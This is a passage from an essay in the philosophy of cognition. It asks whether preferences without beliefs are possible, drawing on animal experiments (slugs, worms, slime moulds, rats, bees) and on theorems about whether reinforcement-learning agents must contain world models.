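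Spurrett accepts Shea's argument and says that these reward predictions are one version of what he calls preferences. So he can't reply that they have no content or can't be inaccurate. He needs to explain why a state that can be inaccurate about payoffs isn't thereby a belief.

Beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, while a desire is for the world to match it. When the meal turns out to be worthless, the agent changes its estimate to match the meal, as it would with a belief. This doesn't by itself make the estimate a belief, because people revise many of their desires in response to facts too. Someone who wants to go to a bakery to buy bread will usually stop wanting to go when she learns that it is closed. Her wish to go was still a desire, even though it depended on what the trip would achieve.

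Her desire for bread doesn't disappear when she reads the sign on the door. In a learning program, the closest equivalent to that desire is the reward for eating, which prediction errors don't correct. The learned values are more like her desire to go to the bakery. They change with experience, but they also move the agent to act, as desires do.

Pain and Mann discuss predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and produces movements by predicting the sensations they would cause. On this theory, before a rat presses a lever, its brain predicts what pressing will feel like. The prediction is false at first, and the rat makes it true by pressing the lever. A prediction can therefore also work as a goal, so the possibility of error isn't enough to classify a state as a belief.

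A better reply to the objection is that an agent can't do much with a value except rank actions and learn other values. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018) describe the "cached" value in model-free learning as an idea of how good a reward is, without specific knowledge of what it is. Even for a single kind of reward, the value leaves out a lot of information. The table compares two options with the same expected payoff.

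| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reward on each try | 50% | 10% |
| Worth of the reward | 10 | 50 |
| Expected payoff | 5 | 5 |
| Average number of tries to get the first reward | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of ten failures in a row | About 0.1% | About 35% |

An agent that stores only the two 5s can't distinguish these options. Suppose it tries A ten times and gets nothing. If it knew how often each option usually gives a reward, it would have good reason to think that A had run out. Ten failures at B would be much weaker evidence that B had run out. But an agent that stores only the values will lower its estimate by the same amount after ten failures at either option, as long as it uses the same learning rate for both.

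It also couldn't tell which option to choose in an emergency. If it needed a reward worth at least 8 to survive the night and had time for one try, it would have a 50% chance with A and only a 10% chance with B. Its values would already put more weight on survival if it had acquired them in similar emergencies. Otherwise, it would need the separate probabilities and rewards to work out new values.

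A value can therefore be accurate or inaccurate, but it isn't a proto-belief, because it doesn't give the agent information that the agent can put to different uses. If we called it a belief about payoffs anyway, even the simplest learned preference would include a belief. But this wouldn't revive the worry that preferences are useless without a separate belief to guide them. In Hume's picture, the merchant's knowledge of the total is separate from his desire to pay, and he could use that knowledge for something else, whereas the Q-learning agent's 9 can't be divided into knowledge and desire.

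This reply works best for animals with few options. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Spurrett doubts that a brain like ours stores separate values for one beer, two beers, three beers and every amount of money, since the list would be too long. He thinks the brain probably generates many values when it needs them, partly by simulating or imagining the results. If so, it uses something like a world model to produce those values, and a person's preferences may depend on beliefs even if a sea slug's don't.

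### Whether either state represents anything

Both objections assume that these states represent something. Brooks's work on robots suggests that this assumption may be unnecessary. An engineer can describe a simple robot by saying which sensor signals affect which motors and which layers override others, without claiming that any part represents an obstacle. If we describe animals in the same way, registering a predator isn't a belief. But then a stronger signal in one circuit doesn't represent a higher payoff either, so Spurrett would have to redescribe preferences.

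Brooks's own position was less extreme. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study with the same title as his best-known paper on the subject, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. He had rejected traditional AI's ways of representing the world and explicit representations of goals, but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". Preferences could fit this position, since they don't have to represent goals.

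Spurrett doesn't think it matters much if we say that preferences "track" payoffs instead of representing them, as long as the preferences have the same function. Someone who rejects representations could then agree that the strength of a fly's response to moist air varies with the payoff and helps to determine what the fly does. They would disagree with Spurrett only about how to describe this.

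The change of wording would also make Spurrett's position more consistent. In reply to the first objection, he says that counting discrimination as representation is too permissive. But the strength of an inborn preference may depend on present conditions as completely as the fly's registering of moisture does. If a state is too fleeting to represent moist air, a value calculated from it should be too fleeting to represent a payoff. It would be better to say that both states track something and that neither is a stored state with several uses.

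The best reason to keep talking about representations is that they can help explain failures. In a reply to critics, Shea gives the example of delusions, which cause problems in patients' lives partly because the patients misrepresent the world. Similarly, we can explain the Q-learning agent's useless trips by saying it overestimates the value of going left. Brooks could say instead that past rewards built up a connection that later experience hasn't yet weakened. For this agent, both explanations predict the same useless trips, and under either one it has no way to choose correctly at the junction of a T-maze after the cue has gone.

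## What animal behaviour and brains show

A programmer can read a Q-learning agent's values from its table, but researchers have to infer an animal's values from its choices and the activity of its nerve cells. Both kinds of evidence can mislead. A reflex with a well-placed threshold can produce excellent choices, and a cell's activity can vary with reward even if the animal doesn't use it to decide anything.

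### Values in the brain

Spurrett points out that eye movements suit this kind of research, since only six muscles move each eye and a monkey can't look at two places at once. Platt and Glimcher (1999) recorded from cells in the parietal cortex of monkeys. Each cell was active before the monkey looked at a particular spot. Two lights appeared, one at that spot, and a central light then changed colour to indicate which one the monkey should look at to earn juice. The researchers varied how much juice each movement earned and how likely each was to be the correct one. Before the central light changed colour, the cells fired more if looking at their spot had a higher expected payoff. When the monkeys could choose freely, their choices and the cells' activity both varied with the relative amounts of juice.

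Juice is only one kind of reward, so this doesn't establish that there is a common currency. Shizgal and Conover (1996) discussed experiments that come closer, in which rats chose between a sugar solution and electrical stimulation of a brain area where stimulation is rewarding. The rats took the sugar when the stimulation was weak and switched as it became stronger. They also preferred sugar and stimulation together to the same stimulation alone. If only the strongest motive counted, as in Sterelny's winner-take-all drives, adding sugar to a more attractive reward should have made no difference. The two rewards seem to have added up, which requires a common scale.

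Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys with the prediction errors of a learning program. Shea's argument relies on the cells' responses to unexpected and missing juice. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells responded to the light and hardly at all to the juice. This is how prediction errors behave when value passes back from a reward to whatever precedes it. But such errors can also train an agent's tendencies to act, so they don't show that the monkey compares values when it chooses.

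In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that brains don't by default represent value on a common scale and use it to choose. The activity of many brain cells correlates with value, but value also correlates with other things, such as how much attention an animal pays to an option. The cells Platt and Glimcher recorded might have fired more because the monkey was attending to the better spot or getting ready to look there. Hayden and Niv suggest that animals could instead learn policies directly, or choose by simple rules of thumb.

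Researchers can test whether a supposed value signal affects choice by altering the signal. Ballesta and colleagues (2020) did this by passing electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that were choosing between juices. A weak current made individual offers more attractive and biased the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction, while a strong current made their choices more variable. These results make it hard to dismiss activity in this area as a by-product of choice. However, the current may have strengthened a tendency to choose an offer without changing any estimate of its worth.

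Sripada points out that a brain could also use values only for learning. So even if Hayden and Niv are right about most decisions, mammals could still have a common currency.

Monkeys and rats may have preferences in Spurrett's sense, but they also store a great deal of information about the world. Studies of their brains can therefore show that preferences exist, but not that an animal could have them without beliefs. Showing that would require studying animals with much simpler nervous systems.

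### Trade-offs in slugs, worms and slime moulds

One species of sea slug doesn't eat its own eggs because a hormone stops its mouth from moving. A related hormone seems to work differently in *Aplysia*, a slug that eats algae. Stuart (1978) injected seven starved *Aplysia* with an extract containing egg-laying hormone, and they stopped eating about 17 minutes later. *Egg laying hormone inhibits a neuron (C-PR)* (1991) reports that the hormone inhibits a neuron that helps arouse the slug when there is food, which may help to suppress feeding. Inhibiting this neuron looks a little more like lowering the value of a meal than stopping the mouth does. But the hormone seems to reduce feeding in general, and hunger didn't outweigh its effect even in starved slugs.

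Pond snails provide another example of a fixed ranking. *Interneuronal Mechanism for Tinbergen's Hierarchical Model of Behavioral Choice* describes a test of 16 snails that had gone two days without food. A strong touch made them withdraw and stop feeding, even with sugar still present, as we would expect if withdrawal always outranked feeding. A snail that weighed the two might ignore a light touch if the food were good enough.

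Researchers once thought that *Pleurobranchaea*, the slug with the hormone that stops it feeding, also had a fixed ranking of behaviours. According to *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance*, early work suggested that escape swimming usually overrode feeding, and feeding overrode withdrawal from a touch. The neurons that produced one behaviour inhibited the others.

However, the slug's response to food depended on how hungry it was. Gillette, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Cost-benefit analysis potential in feeding behavior of a predatory snail*, found that it extends its proboscis and bites when chemicals from food are concentrated enough, and that the fuller the slug is, the higher this concentration must be. It tends to turn away from weaker food stimuli. Its prey may fight back, its own species is cannibalistic, and *A Core Circuit Module for Cost/Benefit Decision*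 notes that an attack may attract another predator, so this avoidance makes sense. The hungriest slugs even attack mildly unpleasant stimuli, such as acidic seawater.

Gillette and colleagues suggest that the slug performs a simple cost-benefit computation. But it is hard to distinguish such a computation from a reflex with an adjustable threshold. Suppose that the slug attacks when

hunger × smell of food > danger

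We could rewrite this as

smell of food > danger / hunger

Suppose a slug attacks when its hunger multiplied by the strength of a smell exceeds the danger. If danger is 6, a slug with a hunger of 2 attacks when the smell is above 3, and one with a hunger of 6 attacks when it is above 1. This rule can be described as a comparison of values or as a smell threshold that falls with hunger. The important question is whether danger is part of the rule. Gillette and colleagues found that the threshold for avoidance was fairly low and fixed, and that feeding, once triggered, suppressed avoidance. Hunger alone could produce this pattern. Better evidence of weighing would be that a richer smell makes up for greater danger in equally hungry slugs.

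A different sea slug, *Berghia*, comes closer to this, because it feeds on anemones that sting. *Hunger state modulates the decision of a nudibranch to pursue or evade* reports that starved slugs endured more stinging than well-fed ones. The starved slugs were more likely to engage with an anemone after touching its tentacles, and less likely to retreat after touching its stinging threads. Stinging is harmful, and the slugs tolerated more of it when food was worth more to them. But hunger could also have this effect by making them less responsive to stings.

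The nervous system of the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* gives some support to interpreting its behaviour in terms of values. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, hunger seems to correspond to how excited the neurons that control attack and feeding are. When they are highly excited, the slug goes for nearly anything that smells like food, and when they are less active, it does nothing or turns away. *Implementing Goal-Directed Foraging Decisions of a Simpler Nervous System in Simulation* describes a virtual slug, Cyberslug, built on the same principles. Cyberslug combines present sensations, hunger and memories of prey into a single appetitive state, which determines whether it approaches or avoids a stimulus. A separate pathway registers where the stimulus is. The virtual slug makes realistic choices in a range of circumstances.

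Cyberslug's appetitive state comes close to a preference in Spurrett's sense. It varies with how much the prey is worth, given the slug's hunger and what it now detects, and it determines what the slug does. It ranks only two actions, and it doesn't need a map or any other stored information about where things are. If real slugs work this way, they are probably the best animal example of what Spurrett has in mind. *Selective prey avoidance learning* reports that *Pleurobranchaea* quickly learned to avoid a stinging slug after biting it, so real slugs do store something, but that memory may only change how attractive a particular smell is.

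Researchers have given the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* a much stricter test, which economists developed for people. It looks for choices that no consistent ranking could explain. Suppose a shopper has $8, and oranges cost $2 and apples $1. She buys three oranges and two apples, although two oranges and three apples would have cost only $7. The next day, oranges cost $1 and apples $2. She spends $8 on two oranges and three apples, although the previous day's combination would now have cost only $7. If she prefers more fruit to less, her first purchase implies that she ranks three oranges and two apples above the other combination, and her second implies the opposite.

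Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, gave worms a similar problem. They held each worm between two streams of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other, so that it could feed from either by moving its head. For 12 minutes, they counted its throat contractions in each stream. A worm has to contract its throat twice as often to get the same amount of food from a stream with half as many bacteria. The worms generally favoured the better food, especially if they had experience of both, but they fed mostly on the other when the better food was sparse enough. Their choices were perfectly consistent across seven combinations of bacterial densities.

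That result is weaker than it sounds, because Katzen and colleagues calculated that random choices would pass this test 87% of the time. They therefore used the worms' behaviour to estimate how the worms would do on a test with 11 combinations, which random choices would pass only 6% of the time. They put the worms' probability of passing at 98% or more, but did not run the test. In the experiment they did run, each worm faced only one combination, so the results showed that the average choices of many worms were consistent but could not show whether any individual's were.

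Worms also don't need to compare values internally to choose consistently. The worms fed at nearly the same rate in both streams, so what they ate depended mostly on where they held their heads. A worm steers by bending its head further to the side where an attractive chemical is becoming more concentrated. If experience makes the smell of the better food more attractive, this steering could produce consistent choices by itself. Katzen and colleagues found smell neurons that responded differently to the two foods, and prior experience increased the difference. But their activity didn't correlate significantly with the utility of what the worms chose. In Spurrett's terms, the worms have an ultimate currency, but it isn't clear whether they have a proximal one.

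Katzen and colleagues mention earlier studies in which worms' choices between pairs of odours usually formed a consistent order, but with a considerable number of exceptions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces irrational choices to effects within single sensory neurons. An inconsistent choice may therefore reflect how a worm senses its options rather than how it values them.

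Slime moulds make similar trade-offs without neurons. Latty and Beekman (2011), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, offered the single-celled *Physarum polycephalum* patches of food that differed in quality and in how much light fell on them. It avoids light, so it had to trade food quality against exposure to light. Its choices between pairs formed a consistent order. But adding a third, worse option made it choose one of the original two more often, which shouldn't happen if each option has a fixed value. This doesn't count against preferences. Spurrett expects the same effect in animals that have them, because nerve cells usually signal comparisons. The experiment does show that trade-offs between unlike things don't require a brain, and perhaps don't require a single state that represents the result. Food and light could each affect growth locally, and the organism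 would end up where it grew fastest.

The table shows what would help to distinguish a preference from something simpler in each case.

| Organism | A simpler explanation | Better evidence of a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Slug laying eggs | A hormone turns feeding off | Enough hunger or good enough food overcomes the hormone |
| Pond snail | Touch always overrides feeding | Better food outweighs a lighter touch |
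| *Pleurobranchaea* | Hunger lowers the threshold for attack | Richer food makes up for greater danger at the same level of hunger |
| Nematode | The worm steers towards the more attractive smell | A single worm chooses consistently, and a signal inside it tracks the value of its options |
| Slime mould | Food and light affect growth locally | One internal state combines them and directs the whole organism |

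### Making a reward worthless

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal has stored what its actions lead to. In the classic experiment, by Adams and Dickinson (1981), rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. The researchers then made the rats averse to one of the foods by feeding it to them away from the lever and injecting them with a drug that made them feel sick. Finally, they put the rats back with the lever but gave them no food. Rats averse to the food they used to press for pressed less than rats averse to the free food.

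The final test had to be run without food. If pressing had still produced the sickening food, the rats could have learned from new experience that pressing had become worthless, as a Q-learning agent would. The free food served as a control. Both groups had been sick and had lost their taste for a food, so they differed only in whether the lever used to produce that food. The rats must have stored some connection between pressing and the particular food it produced, and combined it with what that food was now worth.

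Adams found in 1982 that whether rats keep pressing a lever for food that has become worthless depends on how much practice they have had. Rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less, but those with 500 carried on. Rats can therefore behave like agents with a world model early in training but not later.

A rat's information about its food can be separate from how much it wants that food. After rats had pressed a lever for food, Balleine and Dickinson (1991) made them sick once. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the food again before the test. Until then, they apparently still wanted it, even though they had the information needed to adjust. Knowing what the lever produces is close to a belief, while the value the rat places on the food, which tasting corrects, is closer to a desire.

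Passing a devaluation test can show that an animal has something like a proto-belief, if the stored connection can serve more than one purpose. An animal that fails may still have preferences, as the Q-learning agent does, or it may have only graded tendencies or a fixed habit, and the failure doesn't show which.

Insects can pass a similar test. Mizunami and colleagues (2019), in *Development of behavioural automaticity by extended Pavlovian training in an insect*, taught thirsty crickets that an odour came with water, then let some drink their fill. After drinking, crickets with a little training no longer responded to the odour, but those with a lot of training still did. Practice has a similar effect in rats. However, drinking made water less valuable by reducing the crickets' thirst, and thirst could be part of what triggers the response. The crickets also learned that an odour predicts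 water, not that an action produces it. In a closer match for the rat experiment, researchers would give crickets water for one action and food for another, then spoil only the food.

### Maps in bees

Honeybees provide better evidence that an insect can store information with several uses. Their brains are about a cubic millimetre in volume, yet bees that had been moved away from their usual route took new shortcuts to places they couldn't see, according to research cited in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition* (Coombs and Trestman, 2025). Such shortcuts are a traditional sign of a cognitive map, an idea the psychologist Edward Tolman introduced in 1948.

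A bee might also get home by simpler means, such as recognising a landmark near the hive or keeping track of the distance and direction it has flown since leaving. To rule out some of these possibilities, Cheeseman and colleagues (2014) anaesthetised bees, which shifted their internal clocks so that they misjudged direction from the sun, and released them somewhere else. The bees still got home. Godfrey-Smith accepts this as evidence for maps, but Cheung and other specialists in insect navigation replied the same year that it still wasn't convincing. A bee that remembers how the landscape looks from various places could head for the most familiar view, without storing how those places are arranged.

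A honeybee's dance indicates the direction and distance of food from the hive. In 2023, Wang and colleagues caught bees leaving the hive just after watching a dance, released them elsewhere and tracked them. The bees first flew the direction and distance indicated by the dance, which took them to the wrong place, but they then tended to search towards where the food really was. This search is harder to explain by familiar views alone, because the bees had learned about the place from the dance. It fits Millikan's description of a bee that marks the location of nectar on a map.

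If a bee can use one memory of the landscape to find both its hive and a new source of nectar, that memory is a proto-belief by the definition used here. Bees also seem to value some foods more than others, so they can't show whether preferences or proto-beliefs came first. But they suggest that proto-beliefs don't require a large brain, which is another reason to suspect that any period of preferences without proto-beliefs was short.

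### Which kind of learning came first

The order in which animals acquired different kinds of learning may also provide evidence. Dennett ranked creatures by how sophisticated their methods are for improving behaviour by trial and error. Darwinian creatures improve only through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, repeat actions that have had good results. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can test an action in their heads first, so they can reject a bad idea without being hurt by it. Above these are creatures that use language and other social tools to benefit from what others have learned.

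The middle of this tower fits Spurrett's scenario well. A Skinnerian creature can manage with values and no world model, but a Popperian creature must be able to work out what would happen if it acted. Godfrey-Smith thinks this ability is demanding and that people may be the only clear example of creatures that have it, though some birds and mammals are possibilities. In one experiment he describes, New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children had experience with a puzzle box that should have revealed a new way to get a reward. The children saw the new way, but the crows only repeated actions that had already brought a reward.

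Dennett sometimes uses a looser definition that counts any creature as Popperian if it uses information to avoid trying out actions blindly. Fish would then qualify. Godfrey-Smith objects that even classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, would be enough. A Popperian creature must assess the consequences of an action internally. Rats that stop pressing a lever for a spoiled food meet at least part of this requirement.

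But Godfrey-Smith adds another level, between Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures, that is harder to reconcile with the idea that preferences came first. He calls animals capable of classical conditioning Humean creatures, because Hume described how ideas that occur together come to prompt each other. He uses a 2013 survey by Perry, Barron and Cheng, which found such learning extremely widespread among animals with a left and a right side. Learning from the consequences of one's own actions was patchier. Researchers had reported it in bees, crabs and crickets, but not in spiders, wasps or any kind of worm, although they had classically conditioned many of these animals. Learning from consequences therefore probably evolved several times, unless many lineages lost it or researchers had missed it.

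A difference in mechanism could explain this. Suppose one neuron responds to food and activates a second neuron, which starts feeding. A third neuron responds to a smell and connects only weakly to the second. If connections strengthen whenever two neurons fire together, the smell alone will start feeding after the smell and food have occurred together enough times. The animal doesn't have to register whether anything good happened. Learning from consequences requires a more complex mechanism, because the results of an action must affect whether the animal repeats it.

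If Humean creatures came first, the earliest learners in this sequence stored information about which events go together before they could learn which actions brought rewards. This would suggest that sensitivity to facts is older than sensitivity to value, the reverse of what Spurrett proposes. But a link between a smell and feeding isn't yet a proto-belief, and preferences need not be learned. Godfrey-Smith himself thinks that before animals could learn from reward, they probably adjusted their behaviour to it from moment to moment, staying where conditions were good and leaving where they were bad.

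Classical conditioning may also involve value, with animals learning what a smell is worth as well as what it predicts. Gerber and Hendel (2006) found that fruit fly larvae that had learned to connect an odour with sugar approached the odour in a dish without sugar, but not in one that already had as much sugar as they had learned to expect. The larvae seemed to act on what they had learned only if doing so could lead them to more sugar. Katzen and colleagues mention that nematodes can come to prefer the food they originally liked less if it is paired with cocaine or methamphetamine.

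Rats can even change how much they value a flavour without tasting it again by itself. In an experiment by Balleine, Espinet and Gonzalez that Godfrey-Smith describes, rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime and later an unsweetened lime drink. They then liked orange more than rats given sweetened lime did, as if they had worked out that the sweetness came from the orange. A form of learning that looks elementary in one animal can be sophisticated in another, so its presence in both is weak evidence about what their common ancestor could do.

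It isn't always possible to tell the two kinds of learning apart. The neurobiologist Björn Brembs points out that an animal that presses a lever for food could be learning that the experience of pressing predicts food. Godfrey-Smith replies that a purely Humean creature could learn to expect food whenever the lever went down, but something else would have to make it press the lever again. This defends the distinction in principle, but it doesn't make real cases easy to classify. For example, nematodes that avoid foods that have made them sick could be learning from their own actions or connecting a taste with feeling ill.

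Research since the survey has complicated the pattern. Godfrey-Smith wrote that he didn't know whether anyone had looked for associative learning in box jellyfish, whose behaviour is unusually sophisticated for animals without a left and a right side. Bielecki and colleagues (2023) put some in a tank whose walls had grey and white bars, with low contrast that made the bars look far away. The jellyfish bumped into the walls at first, but within eight minutes they kept further away and hit them about half as often. If they were learning from the results of their own swimming, such learning isn't confined to animals with a left and a right side, such as worms, insects and vertebrates. It could be more than 650 million years old, or have evolved yet another time. But the jellyfish might equally have learned that grey bars predict a bump, so that seeing a bar made them turn as a bump already did.

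In a recent discussion in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Coombs and Trestman's *A Multi-Trait Embodied Framework for the Evolution of Brains and Cognition* compared 35 traits across 17 animal lineages. They concluded that complex brains had evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives, along with flexible limbs, high-resolution eyes and fast movement. The limbs fit Spurrett's argument that a body with many uses needs a good way of choosing among them. But the eyes fit at least as well with Sterelny's account of tracking the world, and finding traits together doesn't show which came first. Turner and colleagues objected that the comparison didn't explain why selection had favoured these traits.

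In their reply to critics, Coombs and Trestman concede that it would have been better to map kinds of learning separately than to group them into broad categories. They also acknowledge that lack of evidence is still a serious problem, especially for little-studied animals. They agree with one critic that treating things as good or bad is ancient, and expect it would be useful to map more specific behaviours of this kind. The most useful map for deciding whether preferences or beliefs came first would record separately which lineages can trade one need against another and which can use one stored fact for several purposes.

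On present evidence, the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* may have preferences without stored beliefs about the world, and honeybees may have both. But slugs have been evolving for as long as bees have, and their ancestors could have had abilities that slugs have since lost. Slugs are related to octopuses, which find their way back to their dens after long, looping trips and often arrive from a new direction. A living animal with preferences and no stored beliefs would still show that such an animal can survive, even if its ancestors were different.

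## What follows for ascribing goals to animals and artificial agents

A slug that weighs a meal against a sting has something like a preference, but it may not have a goal. People say that a slug wants to eat, that a chess program wants to win, and even that a thermostat wants the room at 20°C. Whether these descriptions are true depends on what having a goal requires, and philosophers and psychologists have proposed quite different standards.

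### Standards for having a goal

Dickinson's standard is one of the strictest. In 1990 he and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if we have evidence that the animal acts because it wants some outcome and believes the action will produce it. The action must depend on how much the animal now values the outcome, which devaluation experiments test, and on whether the action really produces that outcome.

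Behaviour can look goal-directed without depending on what it brings about. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that moved away faster than they could run when they approached it, and came towards them when they retreated. The chicks could reach the food only by walking away from it, but they kept chasing it. A thirsty fly that heads for moist air might likewise keep doing so even if it never reached water that way.

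In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, in which a program learns to reproduce correct answers, are not. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to (its instrumental value). His *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) adds that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons.

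Dennett's standard is the most permissive. Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever best serves its desires, given its beliefs. For Dennett, if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs and desires, whatever is going on inside it. This view had influenced the study of animals by 1987, when Heyes's *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology* examined Dennett's argument alongside one by the ethologist Donald Griffin.

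The table shows how these standards apply to a thermostat, to the Q-learning agent in the maze, and to a planner that uses a map of the same maze to work out where each turn leads.

| | Does its action depend on the outcome's value and on what the action does? | Did it learn from what its outputs led to? | Does treating it as rational help to predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Hardly |
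| Model-free learner | Only after new experience | Yes | Yes, until something changes |
| Planner | Yes, for changes that its model covers | Perhaps, but it can also act for reasons | Yes, even in new situations |

A thermostat wired to a cooler by mistake would respond to a cold room by making it colder, much as the chicks chased the bowl. We can say that the thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but this doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict from a description of the switch.

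The standards differ most on the model-free learner. Butlin counts it as an agent. It fails Dickinson's standard because it keeps turning left for several trips after the food has become worthless. The intentional stance works well in the unchanged maze but fails on those trips, because a rational agent that knew the food was bad would turn right. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* mentions that the standard textbook on reinforcement learning makes a similar distinction, comparing model-based learning with goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning with habit.

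Butlin's standard is awkward for animals whose preferences are inborn. A fly with inborn weights for moisture and food hasn't learned from the results of its actions, so it seems not to be an agent, even if it behaves just like a fly that learned the same weights. One could reply that natural selection responded to the results of its ancestors' behaviour, but engineers also adjust thermostats until they work, so another reason is needed to exclude the thermostat. The best reason may be that, unlike the thermostat, which has only a switch, the fly has several needs and something inside it that ranks ways of meeting them.

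An animal's preferences justify saying that it wants one thing more than another, but not that it has a goal in Dickinson's sense, because it can rank its actions well without storing what any of them leads to. Writers could avoid a good deal of confusion about simple animals and programs by saying which of these two claims they mean.

### Why an agent with many goals needs a model

The model-free learner has only one set of values. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that could pursue any goal we gave it would be in a different position. Their agent has a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far and returns an action. A goal can have several steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth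 of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative.

The agent must satisfy a regret bound, which means that for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The proof also assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change.

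Richens and colleagues showed how to recover those probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose we want to know how likely fruit is to fall when the agent shakes a certain branch. We give the agent a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can shake the branch ten times and get fruit at most k times, or shake it ten times and get fruit more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these, so we can see which it chooses.

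If the true probability of getting fruit is 0.7, the chance of getting it at most six times in ten shakes is 35%, and the chance of getting it at most seven times is 62%. An ideal agent will therefore choose "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7. It would switch there only if the probability were between about 0.65 and 0.74, so an observer can infer from its choices that the probability is in that range. With 100 shakes, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. Repeating this for every state, action and result produces a complete model of the world.

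A less reliable agent may choose wrongly when the two alternatives are nearly equally likely, which blurs the point at which it switches. If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered one is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.075. If the agent is only half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the error is still no more than 0.1. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 could be wrong by almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so it might know nothing about such events.

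Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that didn't meet the regret bound. In a random world with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The exception is an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent can act perfectly even though we can't use its choices to put limits on any of the probabilities. To get fruit on its next move, it needs to know only that shaking is more likely to work than pulling, so it would make the same choice whether the chances were 60% and 30% or 6% and 3%.

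The either-or goals are practically bets on the probabilities themselves, which makes this result less surprising. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that this class of goals feels unnatural. An agent that could find food, water and shelter from anywhere might be very bad at guessing whether fruit would fall more than six times in ten. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) makes the related objection that no agent can be competent at every goal in a large enough world, so a capable agent needs to model only the transitions that matter for the goals it can achieve.

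Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. The difference is important for animals because a proto-belief has to guide behaviour, and information that only a mathematician could extract doesn't do that.

They do suggest that an animal that had to succeed at many such tasks without practice, perhaps because failing would kill it, would need a world model whatever its social life or food supply. This fits Spurrett's suggestion that beliefs developed to serve preferences, since an animal would have more use for a model as its wants multiplied. But the theorem is about what a finished agent must contain, so it would also hold for a lineage that acquired its model before its wants.

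### Chance and hidden facts

Two papers from 2026 extend the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that random choice doesn't free an agent from needing the information, as long as δ is less than a half. He also found a simpler set of goals that works for agents that don't choose at random. The agent chooses between getting fruit r times in a row and failing to get it s times in a row. Suppose it prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. If it is choosing correctly, the probability p must satisfy

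(1 − p)⁴ ≤ p ≤ (1 − p)³

which puts p between about 0.28 and 0.32.

Cifuentes's result for hidden facts holds even if every state of the world looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, which the agent can reach without knowing that it has done so. All the agent's knowledge is in its first choice, and after that it can move at random until it has passed through the right state often enough. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes instead, an agent for which everything looked the same could be perfect without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. That seems closer to the situation of an animal, which can be rewarded only through its own body and senses.

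Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, deals with hidden facts in a way that is easier to apply to animals. He reduces prediction to bets with two options, one of which succeeds exactly when the other fails. Suppose that one side of a T-maze gives an 80% chance of success and the other 20%, and that the cue has disappeared. An animal that remembers it can succeed 80% of the time, and one that has forgotten it only 50%, so the forgetful animal's regret is

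1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375

Any animal whose average regret is lower than this must behave differently after the two cues, so some difference inside it must remain once the cue is gone. Nayebi generalises this into a proof that low average regret on such tests requires belief-like memory. Requiring low regret only on average is much more realistic than requiring competence at every goal. He also confirms that agents with one-step goals don't need an accurate model, and stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

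### An agent with one fixed set of values

None of this applies directly to an animal with one fixed set of values, the kind of creature Spurrett has in mind. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much such an agent's behaviour reveals about its world. If we start out knowing nothing about how the world works and then learn which policy is best for some fixed reward, we gain exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions.

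With 100 states and four actions, that comes to 200 bits, exactly enough to record one action for each state. The policy therefore carries information about the world only in the sense that a different world would probably have required a different policy. A good set of reflexes carries information in the same way. So an agent can act perfectly on a single set of values and still lack anything like a full world model.

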